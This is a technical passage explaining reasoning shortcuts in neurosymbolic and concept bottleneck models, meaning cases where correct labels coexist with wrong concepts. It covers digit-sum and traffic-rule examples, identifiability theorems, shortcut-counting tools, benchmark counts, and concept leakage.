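The other mechanism needs labels that fall into unconnected groups. Their example has four kinds of image, showing the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two labels. The first and fourth digits add up to 3, and so do the second and third. No label connects the outer pair with the inner pair. Eight mappings are valid:

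- (0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 2, 1, 3), (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0), with 0 and 3 in the outer positions;
- (1, 0, 3, 2), (1, 3, 0, 2), (2, 0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 0, 1), with 1 and 2 in the outer positions.

Takemura and colleagues attribute all eight assignments to independent exchanges within the two pairs. Those exchanges account for only four, and the other four arise because the two pairs of values can also trade places. Confirming that the second image is a 1 forces the third to be a 2, which leaves (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). The paper's introduction gives the number left as four, but its worked example and a direct count both give two. Removing the remaining shortcut, (3, 1, 2, 0), requires another annotation, on either the first or the fourth image.

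The two mechanisms are more alike than they look. Any renaming that preserves the pairing of 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 is an automorphism of the addition task. There are eight such renamings, including the identity, and applying them to the intended mapping gives all eight valid mappings. The valid mappings therefore form a single orbit, as in the successor task, but the addition task needs two annotations while the successor task needs one. A rotation in the successor task changes every value, so confirming any one value rules out both rotations. In the addition task, exchanging 0 and 3 leaves 1 and 2 unchanged, so confirming the 1 doesn't rule out that exchange.

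### Shortcuts without symmetry

Studying only one-to-one mappings simplifies the algebra, but training on labels alone doesn't enforce that restriction. With the four labelled sums of the digits 0 to 4, the intended mapping is the only valid one-to-one mapping. Two others are valid if different digits can map to the same value. One maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and 3 to 2, so 2 + 3 still gives 5 and 2 + 4 gives 3 + 3 = 6. The other maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2.

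Mergers can far outnumber renamings. Takemura and colleagues counted 35 shortcuts in the full version of the task with restricted sums, where the odd digits also occur in only four sums. Only one of the 35 is one-to-one, and it combines the earlier misreading of the even digits with its reverse for the odd digits.

For yes-or-no concepts, Xu proves that *monotone* rules have no useful value symmetry, even if each position may have its own renaming. A rule is monotone if switching a concept from 0 to 1 never switches the label from 1 to 0. This is a large class that includes the traffic rule and any other rule built from "and" and "or" without "not". If flipping some set of concepts never changes the label, then the label is the same when those concepts are all 0 as when they are all 1, with the other concepts held fixed. Every other setting of the concepts in the set lies between these two,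 so a monotone rule must give it the same label. Hence the concepts in the set never affect the label.

The traffic rule therefore has no value symmetry, but it still allows 26 shortcuts when the extractor takes the whole scene as input. An engineer who checked only for renamings would miss all of them.

Xu also measures the share of a rule's ambiguity that renamings can explain. The method is to list every concept vector that produces a given label and count the pairs in which some renaming turns one vector into the other.

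The renaming may differ between positions, and it only has to preserve that one label. By this measure, renamings explain all of the ambiguity in digit sums. For example, renaming 2 to 4 in the first position and 7 to 5 in the second turns (2, 7) into (4, 5), which keeps the sum at 9, although the same renaming would change other sums.

With yes-or-no concepts, renamings account for every hidden mislabelling only if, for each label, the set of concept vectors leading to it has as many vectors as there are flips that preserve the set, counting the identity, which flips nothing. XOR meets this condition because each label has two vectors and two such flips. The traffic rule does not, because three vectors lead to "stop" and only the identity preserves that set.

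The full driving rule for BDD-OIA fails by a much larger margin. It has 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, and 812,250 combinations of them lead to "stop" with no turn allowed. Xu found only one flip that preserves this set, on a concept named "follow" that never affects the action. Renamings leave 99.9999% of the pairs unexplained, including the confusion of pedestrians with red lights. Even when impossible scenes are excluded, such as those with both a red and a green light, at least 96.97% remain unexplained for every combination of actions.

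### Concepts of different types

Xu's main criticism of the earlier algebra is that it does not cover tasks whose concepts have different sets of values. The definition of the automorphism group applies one renaming to one set of values and assumes that there are as many kinds of image as values. Digits fit this definition well, but CLE4EVR, a benchmark with images of two objects, does not, because its concepts are colour, shape, material and size, which have different sets of values. Xu finds that four of the eight benchmarks in the earlier paper, including BDD-OIA, fall outside the definition.

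An engineer could make CLE4EVR fit the definition by numbering the values of each attribute from 0 and treating equal numbers as the same value. Xu tried this on the benchmark's rule, which checks whether the two objects match in colour, shape and material. With two colours, three shapes and two materials, the objects can match in 12 ways, which form 66 pairs. A single renaming of the numbers relates only six of these pairs, so the other 90.91% seem unexplained. Giving each position its own renaming explains them all. The numbering also makes some results accidental, because which shape the renaming left unchanged depended on the order of the shapes in a configuration file.

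Xu devised the numbering scheme and doesn't claim that the published shortcut counts are wrong under whatever encoding Takemura and colleagues used. The criticism doesn't affect their theorems, but it does mean that their definition can't be applied to mixed attributes until someone chooses a translation, and that the result can depend on which one they choose.

Xu proposes a separate renaming for each position, or for each type of attribute, depending on the extractor. If one network reads the colour of both objects, any renaming of colours applies to both. If each object has its own network, the renamings can differ.

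### Symmetry, architecture and optimisation

We can't tell from a list of symmetries which errors a trained network will make. To find out, Xu trained small shared networks on pairs of MNIST digits, using only the sum or only the product as the label. Each task had ten training runs, each with 2,000 held-out pairs, 20 for every combination of digits. Xu counts a shortcut whenever the network gets a pair's digits wrong but its label right. This is looser than defining a shortcut as a relabelling that preserves every label, so "masked error" is the better term for these cases.

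The networks trained on sums made 647 errors in 20,000 evaluations, and every error changed the label. Those trained on products misread at least one digit in 602 evaluations, but the product was still right in 94 of these. The true product was 0 in all 94.

Multiplication by zero explains the location. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network gives to a 0 in each image, the probability of the label 0 is

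1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

When p₁ is 1, this equals 1 for any p₂, so the label provides no correction for the second digit. For any other product, an error in one digit leaves the label right only if the other digit is also wrong in a way that gives the same product. Xu then changed the operation so that 7 acted as zero had, and retrained the networks. All 33 masked errors moved to 7.

Xu concludes that symmetry shows where masked errors are possible but doesn't predict where they will occur. When the same renaming must apply to both positions, 13 of the possible sums and products include digit pairs that no renaming can turn into each other. The sum 2 is one of them, since a renaming can't turn the equal digits (1, 1) into the unequal digits (0, 2). Twelve of the 13 produced no masked errors in 12,000 evaluations, and the thirteenth was the product 0.

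The architecture made little difference either. With a separate network for each position, the product task gave 101 masked errors, again all where the product was 0. The sum task gave one, in which the networks read a 2 and a 7 as a 7 and a 2.

The effect of optimisation is harder to isolate. Xu simulated networks that misread each digit independently, at the same rates as the trained ones. In the simulation, 99.9% of the masked errors occurred in pairs with product 0, so training isn't needed to explain their location. But the simulation predicted 6.2 masked errors per run, and the trained networks averaged 9.4. Xu suspects that training coordinates the errors in the two positions, but presents this as an interpretation. Annotating the digits in a quarter of the pairs with product 0 didn't reduce the number of masked errors.

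All of these figures come from one preprint, on tasks in which every digit pair occurs. Neither the sum nor the product then has a value symmetry, so no systematic renaming of the digits would have kept every label correct. The figures therefore cover only isolated errors and can't be used to estimate how often a network trained on XOR would learn to flip every bit.

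## When label accuracy is enough to fix the concepts

Correct labels imply correct concepts when the extractor cannot substitute one concept vector for another with the same label. The rule can prevent such substitutions, and so can the extractor's architecture combined with the right training pairs. Each guarantee depends on assumptions that a developer has to check.

### Rules with a different label for every concept vector

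An output function is *injective* if no two concept vectors share a label. Marconato and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of yes-or-no concepts. OR gives three of the four vectors the label 1, so it permits shortcuts. The rule 2c₁ + c₂ gives the four vectors the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under this rule every wrong concept vector produces a wrong label, so the share of examples with a wrong concept equals the label error rate. The 3/n limit therefore applies to the concepts too. After 10,000 correct labels, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three examples in 10,000 contain a wrong concept.

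This holds for any extractor, including one that takes in the whole input at once, but the rule needs as many labels as there are concept vectors. For two digits, the label could be 10c₁ + c₂, the two-digit number they form. An annotator who writes down that number has written down both digits, so labeling with an injective rule amounts to annotating the concepts.

The condition has to cover every vector the extractor could output, not just those in the data. Suppose the driving footage shows only empty streets and streets with a red light. These two kinds of scene have different labels, but the extractor can still output "pedestrian" for every red light without making any label wrong.

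### Extremality

The shortcut counts cover only *deterministic* relabellings, which give one answer per concept vector. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* shows that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts and its output function has a property called *extremality*, an extractor can't get perfect labels by spreading probability over several answers.

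An extractor can mix two concept vectors with different labels by putting probability λ on one and 1 − λ on the other, where 0 < λ < 1. The output function is extremal if every such mixture gives its most probable label a lower probability than at least one of the two vectors alone gives its own most probable label.

For example, when the label is the sum of two digits, the vectors (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the sums 1 and 2 with certainty. An extractor that puts 70% on the first vector and 30% on the second gives the sum 1 a probability of 0.7 and the sum 2 a probability of 0.3. No choice of λ raises either probability to 1, so the extractor can't reach the best possible label score by mixing the two vectors.

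A pipeline could split its probability between concept vectors without making the correct label less likely only if the vectors have the same sum, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0). But if that split keeps every label right, then so does always choosing (1, 0), which is a deterministic shortcut. A task without deterministic shortcuts therefore rules out such splits too. If the output function is also extremal, every pipeline that gives the correct labels the highest possible probability has the correct concepts. This theorem also assumes that each input has definite concepts and that each concept vector has exactly one label. The 2025 paper proves it for pipelines that may also learn the second stage, which includes a fixed rule as a special case.

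DeepProbLog satisfies extremality, and so do Logic Tensor Networks if their versions of "and" and "or" come from a standard family of fuzzy operators. A second stage that uses only the most probable concept vector fails the condition. It would treat the 70/30 mixture as (0, 1) and give the sum 1 a probability of 1, so training on the labels would not push the extractor to be more certain. The 2025 paper prints the condition with "less than or equal to", which this second stage would satisfy. Marconato and colleagues use the strict inequality in their overview, and the theorem needs it.

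Digit addition with a shared extractor has no shortcuts when all pairs occur, so it can be used to test the theory on real networks. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability*, DeepProbLog reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.98 for the sums and 0.99 for the digits.

### Label accuracy is weaker than label likelihood

The theorem is about the probability that a pipeline gives to the correct label, while a held-out score usually counts how often the most probable label is correct. The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose the data contain all pairs of the digits 1 to 8, and a shared extractor with ten outputs reads every image of a digit a as follows:

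- a + 1 with probability 0.36;
- a with probability 0.32;
- a − 1 with probability 0.32.

For a pair (a, b), the correct sum a + b has probability 0.32² + 2 · 0.36 · 0.32 ≈ 0.33. The next most probable sum, a + b + 1, has probability 0.23. A system that outputs the most probable sum therefore has 100% label accuracy, even though its most probable digit is wrong for every image. This task has no deterministic shortcuts, so a count of zero deterministic shortcuts doesn't rule out wrong digits.

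The example is contrived, because training would push the probability of the correct sum well above a third. A developer could also detect the problem easily, since the average label loss is −ln 0.33, or about 1.1, when it should be close to 0. Another check is to compute the label from the most probable digits, as y = β(c), which would show that every sum is too high by 2. The results below assume that the pipeline computes its labels this way.

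### The shared extractor and constant vectors

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, studied pipelines that apply one extractor to each of k separate parts of the input. Their condition on the output function, as Marconato and colleagues present it, concerns only the constant vectors, such as (3, 3) or (7, 7). The function is *k-unambiguous* if

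β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

The sum passes for any number of digits, because k copies of c add up to k · c, which differs for every c. XOR fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, which lets the extractor that flips every bit still produce correct labels. The parity of three bits passes, since (0, 0, 0) gives 0 and (1, 1, 1) gives 1. "Same or different" fails because all ten constant pairs have the label "same".

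Constant vectors matter because a shared extractor makes the same error on every entry. If it reads a 3 as a 5, it reads (3, 3) as (5, 5), and under addition the label changes from 6 to 10. In a task that passes the test, any systematic misreading therefore produces a wrong label on some constant vector, provided the data include constant vectors.

The same reasoning gives a bound for extractors that misread only some images. Suppose that a share m of all images show the value a and come out as b. If the k parts of each input are independent draws, all k of them belong to this group with probability mᵏ. The label should then be β(a, …, a), but the pipeline computes β(b, …, b), which is different. The label error is therefore at least mᵏ, so m is at most the label error to the power 1/k. Adding up all the possible confusions gives the published bound:

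concept error ≤ constant · (label error)^(1/k), when the label error is small.

Ten thousand correct labels put the label error below 0.0003. With k = 2 parts, the concept error is then at most the constant times √0.0003 ≈ 0.017. The kth root of 0.0003 grows quickly with k, to 0.067 for k = 3 and 0.36 for k = 8.

The constant matters because ten digits allow 90 different confusions, and adding up 90 limits of 0.017 gives a useless bound above 1. But the 90 kinds of double misreading exclude one another, so the label error is at least the sum of the 90 values of m². That sum is at least e²/90, where e is the total concept error, which gives the tighter bound e ≤ √90 · 0.017 ≈ 0.16. The guarantee that at most 16% of digits are wrong is still far weaker than the 0.03% on the labels.

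### How good the guarantee is for particular rules

For the sum of two digits, a much stronger bound follows from one more fact. If the extractor misreads exactly one of the two digits, the sum is always wrong. With independent draws this happens with probability 2e(1 − e), so

2e(1 − e) ≤ label error.

For a label error of 0.0003, this leaves only values of e below 0.00015 or above 0.99985. The earlier limit of 16% excludes the second range, so fewer than two digits in 10,000 are wrong. Even 300 correct sums put the digit error below about 0.5%. In this task, checking the digits in those 300 pairs directly would tell a developer little more.

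Other rules come close to the general bound. One example is an alarm that sounds only if two detectors both fire, which is the AND of two bits. It passes the test, since (0, 0) gives 0 and (1, 1) gives 1. Suppose real detections are so rare that nearly every bit is 0, and the extractor reads 1.7% of these 0s as 1. The alarm sounds wrongly only when both readings are wrong, with probability 0.017² ≈ 0.0003. The concept error is nearly 60 times the label error, and no general theorem for k = 2 could improve on a square-root bound.

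Wang, Tsamoura and Roth also derive how many training examples are enough. Suppose the trained extractor labels its whole training set correctly and some extractor of the same type would label all possible data correctly. To bring the concept error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples m must satisfy

m ≥ C₀ · (η₁/εᵏ) · (η₂ · log(1/εᵏ) + log(1/δ) + η₃).

C₀ is a universal constant, and the three η values depend on the number of labels, the flexibility of the extractor and k. The factor 1/εᵏ dominates. For a concept error of 1%, this factor is 10,000 with two parts and a million with three. Halving the permitted error multiplies it by four for k = 2 and by 256 for k = 8. The overview doesn't give values for the constants, so a developer can use the formula to see how the requirement grows but not to calculate how many images to collect.

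Testing one finished model on held-out data is simpler because the flexibility of the extractor no longer matters. We can substitute the 3/n limit on the label error directly into the bound. For the alarm, proving that the concept error is below 1% requires a label error below 0.01%, which takes 30,000 correct labels to establish.

The condition on constant vectors can also be stricter than necessary. The difference of two digits, c₁ − c₂, fails it because every constant pair gives 0. Yet a shared extractor has no shortcut if all digit pairs occur, because preserving every difference would require shifting all the digits by the same amount, which would push 0 or 9 out of range. If the data contain no images of a 9, the extractor can read every digit as one higher and still get every difference right. A rule that meets the condition prevents shortcuts even when the range of digits has such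 gaps, unlike the difference rule.

It does not protect against gaps in the pairings. The overview omits the assumption that the parts are independent draws, but the argument for the bound fails without that assumption or a similar one. The task with only four sums of even digits uses addition, which passes the test, but it still has shortcuts because its data contain no constant vectors.

### Which pairs of digits fix a sum

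For sums, the role of the data has a complete and fairly simple answer. Let d(a) be the offset by which a shared extractor misreads the digit a, so that it outputs a + d(a). If the pair (a, b) occurs in the data and its label is right, then

a + d(a) + b + d(b) = a + b, and so d(a) + d(b) = 0.

Any two digits that occur together must have opposite offsets. We can draw the digits as points and connect two points if their pair occurs. Within a connected group, the offset of one digit determines the offsets of all the others, because only the sign changes from each digit to the next.

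If a digit is paired with itself, as in (a, a), then 2d(a) = 0, so d(a) = 0, and every digit connected to a is correct too. An odd cycle has the same effect. With the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a), going once around the triangle changes the sign three times, which gives d(a) = −d(a), so d(a) = 0.

A group with neither can be split into two sides so that every pair in the data takes one digit from each side. The extractor can then read every digit on one side as d too high and every digit on the other as d too low, for any d that keeps the readings within the range of available digits.

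*MNIST-Half* is the earlier task from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* with the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The digits 0 and 1 form one group, and the doubled 0 makes both of them correct. The digits 2, 3 and 4 form another group, with 2 on one side and 3 and 4 on the other. If the 2 moves up by d, the 3 and the 4 move down by d:

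| Offset d | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 4 becomes | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

An offset of 3 would turn the 2 into a 5, and an offset of −1 would turn the 4 into a 5, but 5 is outside the range. The two shortcuts described earlier are therefore the only ones, and neither is one-to-one.

The number of outputs also matters. If the extractor kept all ten outputs from 0 to 9, the offset could be any integer from −2 to 3, and the same four sums would allow five shortcuts.

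The task with four sums of even digits works the same way. Its pairs 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 connect all five digits, with 0, 2 and 4 on one side and 6 and 8 on the other. The first side can move up by 0 to 5 while the second moves down by the same amount, which gives six readings. The odd digits also have four sums and six readings. Together they allow 6 · 6 combinations, and excluding the correct one leaves the 35 shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues counted by computer.

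A few extra training examples can remove such freedom. Marconato and colleagues describe a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A model can get both sums right while misreading all four digits, and more images of 4 + 5 would not prevent this. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces the model to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

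### Testing on combinations that training left out

A held-out set from the same source repeats the pairs in the training data, so it adds no new equations, but new pairs do. In MNIST-Half, the pair 3 + 4 never occurs in training. The correct sum is 7, but a pipeline with an offset of 1 reads the pair as 2 + 3 and outputs 5, and one with an offset of 2 reads it as 1 + 2 and outputs 3. Any other new pair that contains a 2, 3 or 4 would also expose both shortcuts.

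Not every unseen pair is useful, though. In the task with even digits, training also leaves out 0 + 8 and 2 + 6. An extractor that reads 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3 still gets 8 for both. Each pair has one digit from each side, so the offsets cancel as they do in training. To catch these misreadings, a tester has to pair digits from the same side, such as 0 and 2. If the pipeline also gets those pairs right, its score proves as much about the digits as if the pairs had been in the training data.

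*Shortcuts and Identifiability* reports a test of this kind in which the label was the parity of the sum of two digits. The training pairs were even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, with the first digit's parity listed first. A concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels had a label F1 score of 0.99 on held-out pairs of these three types, but 0.01 on even-odd pairs, which were absent from training. One shortcut that would produce this result reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracts the second from the first. This gives the correct label for all three training types, but gives −1 instead of 1 for every even-odd pair.

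The test worked because that model also learns its second stage, which can treat the two positions differently. With the fixed parity rule and a shared extractor, even-odd pairs would reveal nothing, because the extractor reads a 4 and a 3 as the same two values in either order, and the parity of their sum doesn't depend on the order. Before choosing new combinations, a tester should work out which shortcuts those combinations could expose in the pipeline being tested.

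An extractor that processes the whole input can also get the concepts right for every combination in the training data but wrong for one it has never seen, as Marconato and colleagues point out. A driving model might recognise red lights and pedestrians perfectly when they appear separately but fail when they appear together. A guarantee for the observed combinations extends to others only if the architecture ensures it, as a shared extractor does.

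### Checking a task before training

To check a task before training, a developer needs to know the rule, the combinations in the data, and the type of extractor. For sums, the check can be done by hand. For other rules, the number of relabellings soon becomes too large to list. Three yes-or-no concepts have about 16.8 million relabellings, and five have about 10⁴⁸.

Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) included a counting tool, countrss, in their benchmark collection *rsbench*. Marconato and colleagues explain that it represents each relabelling as a table of zeros and ones, where a 1 marks which predicted value a true value turns into. The tool then encodes the requirement that every observed label stays correct as a logical formula about these entries. Each solution is one valid relabelling, so the number of solutions gives the number of shortcuts. In the driving task, a table that swaps red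 lights and pedestrians is a solution, but the formula rules out a table that never reports a pedestrian, because it gives the wrong label for a scene with a pedestrian and no red light.

Exact counting is too slow for most realistic tasks, so countrss uses an approximate counter whose answer is close to the true number with high probability. It also assumes that each predicted concept depends on a single true concept, since the formula would otherwise be far too large. The count therefore misses some important shortcuts, such as an output that switches on for both red lights and pedestrians, which depends on two true concepts. If a network takes the whole scene as input, a count of zero doesn't guarantee that there are no shortcuts.

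The method of Takemura and colleagues searches for shortcuts one by one rather than estimating their number. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer states the conditions that a solution must meet and a solver lists all the solutions. The program allows any assignment of one value to each kind of image, provided the assignment contradicts no label. The method first checks that the intended mapping satisfies all the labels, then excludes that mapping and searches for others. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for. If a developer only needs to know whether a shortcut exists, the solver can stop at the first one.

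They ran the search on eight tasks from rsbench, once for all mappings and once for one-to-one mappings only:

| Task | Subject | Kinds of output | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | arithmetic | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | arithmetic | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | arithmetic | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | visual logic | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
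| Kandinsky | visual logic | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

All eight have shortcuts when any mapping is possible. The zeros in the last column apply only if something other than the labels forces the extractor to use every value exactly once.

The lower four rows are limited evidence about the full benchmarks, because Takemura and colleagues replaced the training data for these tasks with two to eight synthetic examples and reduced Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so a count of zero on a few examples would also guarantee zero on the full dataset. A large count doesn't show that the full dataset has many shortcuts, because the additional examples might rule most of them out. The solver also stopped at 10,000, so the largest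 entries are minimum values for the small example sets, but not for the full benchmarks.

Each search took between about 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. No method can be this fast on every task unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a shortcut by checking it against the labels, but there is no known way to give a short proof for every task that has none. They turn any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond exactly to the ways of making the formula true, so a fast test for shortcuts would also be a fast test for formulas that can never be true. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true. These results concern the worst case, and a particular rule may be easy, as addition is.

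### How many concept labels settle the rest

If the check finds shortcuts, a few concept labels may be enough to identify the intended mapping. Takemura and colleagues imagine a developer who can ask for the true value of one kind of image at a time and choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Suppose there are s shortcuts and r possible values. Each answer is one of r values, so q answers can distinguish at most r^q mappings. The developer has to distinguish s + 1 of them, which requires

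q ≥ log_r(s + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

In the other direction, it is always enough to ask about every kind of image on which the valid mappings disagree.

The earlier example with four kinds of image and two sums of 3 has eight valid one-to-one mappings, so it needs at least log₄ 8 = 1.5 questions, which rounds up to two. Two are enough if they are about images from different sums, such as the first and the second. Asking about the first and the fourth is not enough, because the first answer already determines the fourth. Takemura and colleagues therefore recommend always asking about the kind of image for which the remaining mappings give the largest number of different values.

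For sums without the one-to-one restriction, one correct digit fixes the offset of its whole group, so the developer needs one concept label for each group whose offset can still change. MNIST-Half needs one label and MNIST-EvenOdd needs two. In the experiments, a simpler procedure, which repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes one value that the shortcut gets wrong, needed the same number of labels.

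The procedure did much worse on the driving tasks. For BDD-OIA, it had to fix all 21 outputs, so the labels in the small synthetic set saved no annotation. For SDD-OIA, it still hadn't finished after 100 rounds, which Takemura and colleagues attribute to weak constraints and the difficulty of finding a minimal repair. That doesn't fit their description of the procedure. Each round fixes an output that was still open, so 21 rounds must be enough for 21 outputs, however weak the labels are. The failure more likely comes from how they encoded or ran the task.

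## Pipelines that also learn the second stage

A learned output function can adapt to the extractor's errors, which a fixed rule such as addition cannot. It can also use information in the concept scores that is unrelated to the named concepts.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pipeline that predicts concepts such as "bone spur" from a knee X-ray and computes an arthritis grade from those predictions alone. This design is meant to let a radiologist ask why the model graded a knee as severely arthritic and correct errors in its interpretation of the X-ray.

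They compared three orders of training. Below, L_C is the loss on the concepts, L_Y is the loss on the label, and the sums run over the training examples.

- *Independent* training chooses f to minimise Σ L_C(f(x), g) and, separately, chooses β to minimise Σ L_Y(β(g), y).
- *Sequential* training chooses f in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses β to minimise Σ L_Y(β(f(x)), y).
- *Joint* training chooses f and β together to minimise Σ [L_Y(β(f(x)), y) + λ · L_C(f(x), g)].

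The weight λ sets how much the concepts count in joint training. As λ approaches 0, it becomes ordinary training on labels, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training.

Independent training fits β only to true concepts, so β can't learn to exploit patterns in the extractor's output. In use, β receives predicted concepts, which contain errors absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a weakness of the method. Sequential training removes the mismatch by training β on the extractor's actual output, so β can use any regularity in it. Joint training also changes the extractor, f. The label loss reaches f through β, which pushes f to encode in the concept scores any information that helps predict the label.

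Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts and on 11,788 bird photographs from the CUB dataset, with 112 yes-or-no attributes and 200 species. The knee error is a root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Bird label error | Bird concept error | Knee label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
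| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Labels only | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

On the bird dataset, joint training lowers label error by more than four percentage points but barely changes concept error. The table can't show whether the gain comes from slightly more accurate concepts or from extra information in the concept scores.

The bird concepts are also a weaker check than they look. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species had. An extractor that recognised the species and looked up its attributes would therefore have perfect concept accuracy, even on photographs where the wings aren't visible.

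### When concepts and rule are wrong together

Many pipelines learn β without any concept labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to this case. The definition of a shortcut has to change, because requiring the relabelling α to be the identity is now too strict. A pipeline that inverts "red light" in both stages has still learned the right distinction and the right rule.

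The paper therefore accepts any pipeline that matches the true one after reordering and renaming. Let β* be the true rule, π a reordering of the concepts, and ψ a one-to-one renaming of each concept's values. A pipeline has the *intended semantics* if, for some π and ψ,

α(g) = ψ(π(g)) and β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

The extractor reorders and renames the concepts, and the output function undoes both before applying the true rule. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a pipeline that gives the correct labels the highest possible probability but lacks the intended semantics.

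The traffic rule shows how much freedom a learned β adds. Suppose β assigns "go" to m of the four concept vectors and "stop" to the other 4 − m. The extractor can send the empty street to any of the m vectors and each of the three other scenes to any of the 4 − m, which gives m · (4 − m)³ relabellings. Four functions have m = 1, six have m = 2 and four have m = 3, so the number of pairs (α, β) with perfect labels is

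4 · 27 + 6 · 16 + 4 · 3 = 216.

Eight of these have the intended semantics, because the concepts can be ordered in two ways and inverted in four. The other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed.

The gap widens quickly with more concept values. For the parity of the sum of two digits from 0 to 4, the paper gives 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. A direct count for a shared extractor and all 25 digit pairs gives 179 with a fixed rule and about 58 million with a learned one, so the published figures are probably for a narrower set-up.

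### When both stages can be recovered

The theorem on extremal output functions applies here too. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts and β is extremal, every pipeline that maximizes label likelihood has the intended semantics.

Digit addition with a shared extractor meets the condition when all pairs of digits occur. Pairing 3 and 5 each with a 0 gives different sums, so the extractor must give the 3 and the 5 different outputs, or β could not produce both labels. The same holds for any two different digits, so the relabelling is one-to-one, and the labels then determine β for every pair of outputs. The naming remains free, so the extractor may output 7 for every 3, provided β adds correctly under the new names.

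By the same argument, the label "same or different" has no joint shortcuts, although it allows millions of renamings when the rule is fixed. The looser definition counts all of those renamings as intended. So the theorem guarantees that the pipeline can tell the digits apart, but it doesn't identify which output stands for which digit. In experiments, researchers match the outputs to annotated examples to find out, so they still need some concept labels.

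*Shortcuts and Identifiability* tested concept bottleneck models trained without concept labels. To score a learned rule, the experimenters matched the concept names, fed the true concepts into β, and checked the resulting labels. All scores below are F1 scores.

| Task | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
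| Objects in a scene | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The last task is to sort computer-generated scenes of two to four objects into three classes defined by a logical formula. The addition result agrees with the theorem. In the other two tasks, the models predict most labels correctly but learn both the concepts and the rule poorly. A model can learn poor concepts even when it is given the correct rule. DeepProbLog, which received the parity rule in advance, scored 0.99 on labels but only 0.43 on digits.

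For the version of the parity task without even-odd pairs, the experimenters also varied what they supplied. "Rule examples", which are true concept vectors with their labels, train β directly.

| Concept labels | Rule examples | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 |

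Concept labels alone raised the score on the unfamiliar pairs to 0.40, still below guessing. They teach the extractor to recognize the digits, but β is never trained on an even digit followed by an odd one, so its training doesn't determine the label it gives that combination. Rule examples alone didn't improve the score, since a correct rule doesn't help if the extractor merges the digits.

### How a concept score carries extra information

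Concept labels constrain the extractor but don't fully determine its output. People read a score such as 0.9 for "red light" as yes or no by rounding at 0.5. Most concept bottleneck models pass the unrounded score, called a *soft* concept, to the output function β, which can therefore return different outputs for two scores that a person would read the same way.

Consider a driving model with these scores:

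| Scene | "Red light" score | Rounded | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | go |
| Pedestrian only | 0.4 | 0 | stop |
| Red light only | 0.9 | 1 | stop |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | stop |

The "pedestrian" output is always correct, at exactly 0 or 1, but β does not use it and instead stops the car whenever the "red light" score is above 0.25. Concept accuracy and label accuracy are both 100%, yet the car stops for pedestrians because of *leakage*, the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 in a score that is supposed to be about traffic lights.

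Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training, and even when the concepts are irrelevant to the label. Their label was whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always 0 and carried no information about the label. They trained the extractor first, without labels, and then trained β on its scores. The pipeline predicted parity with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

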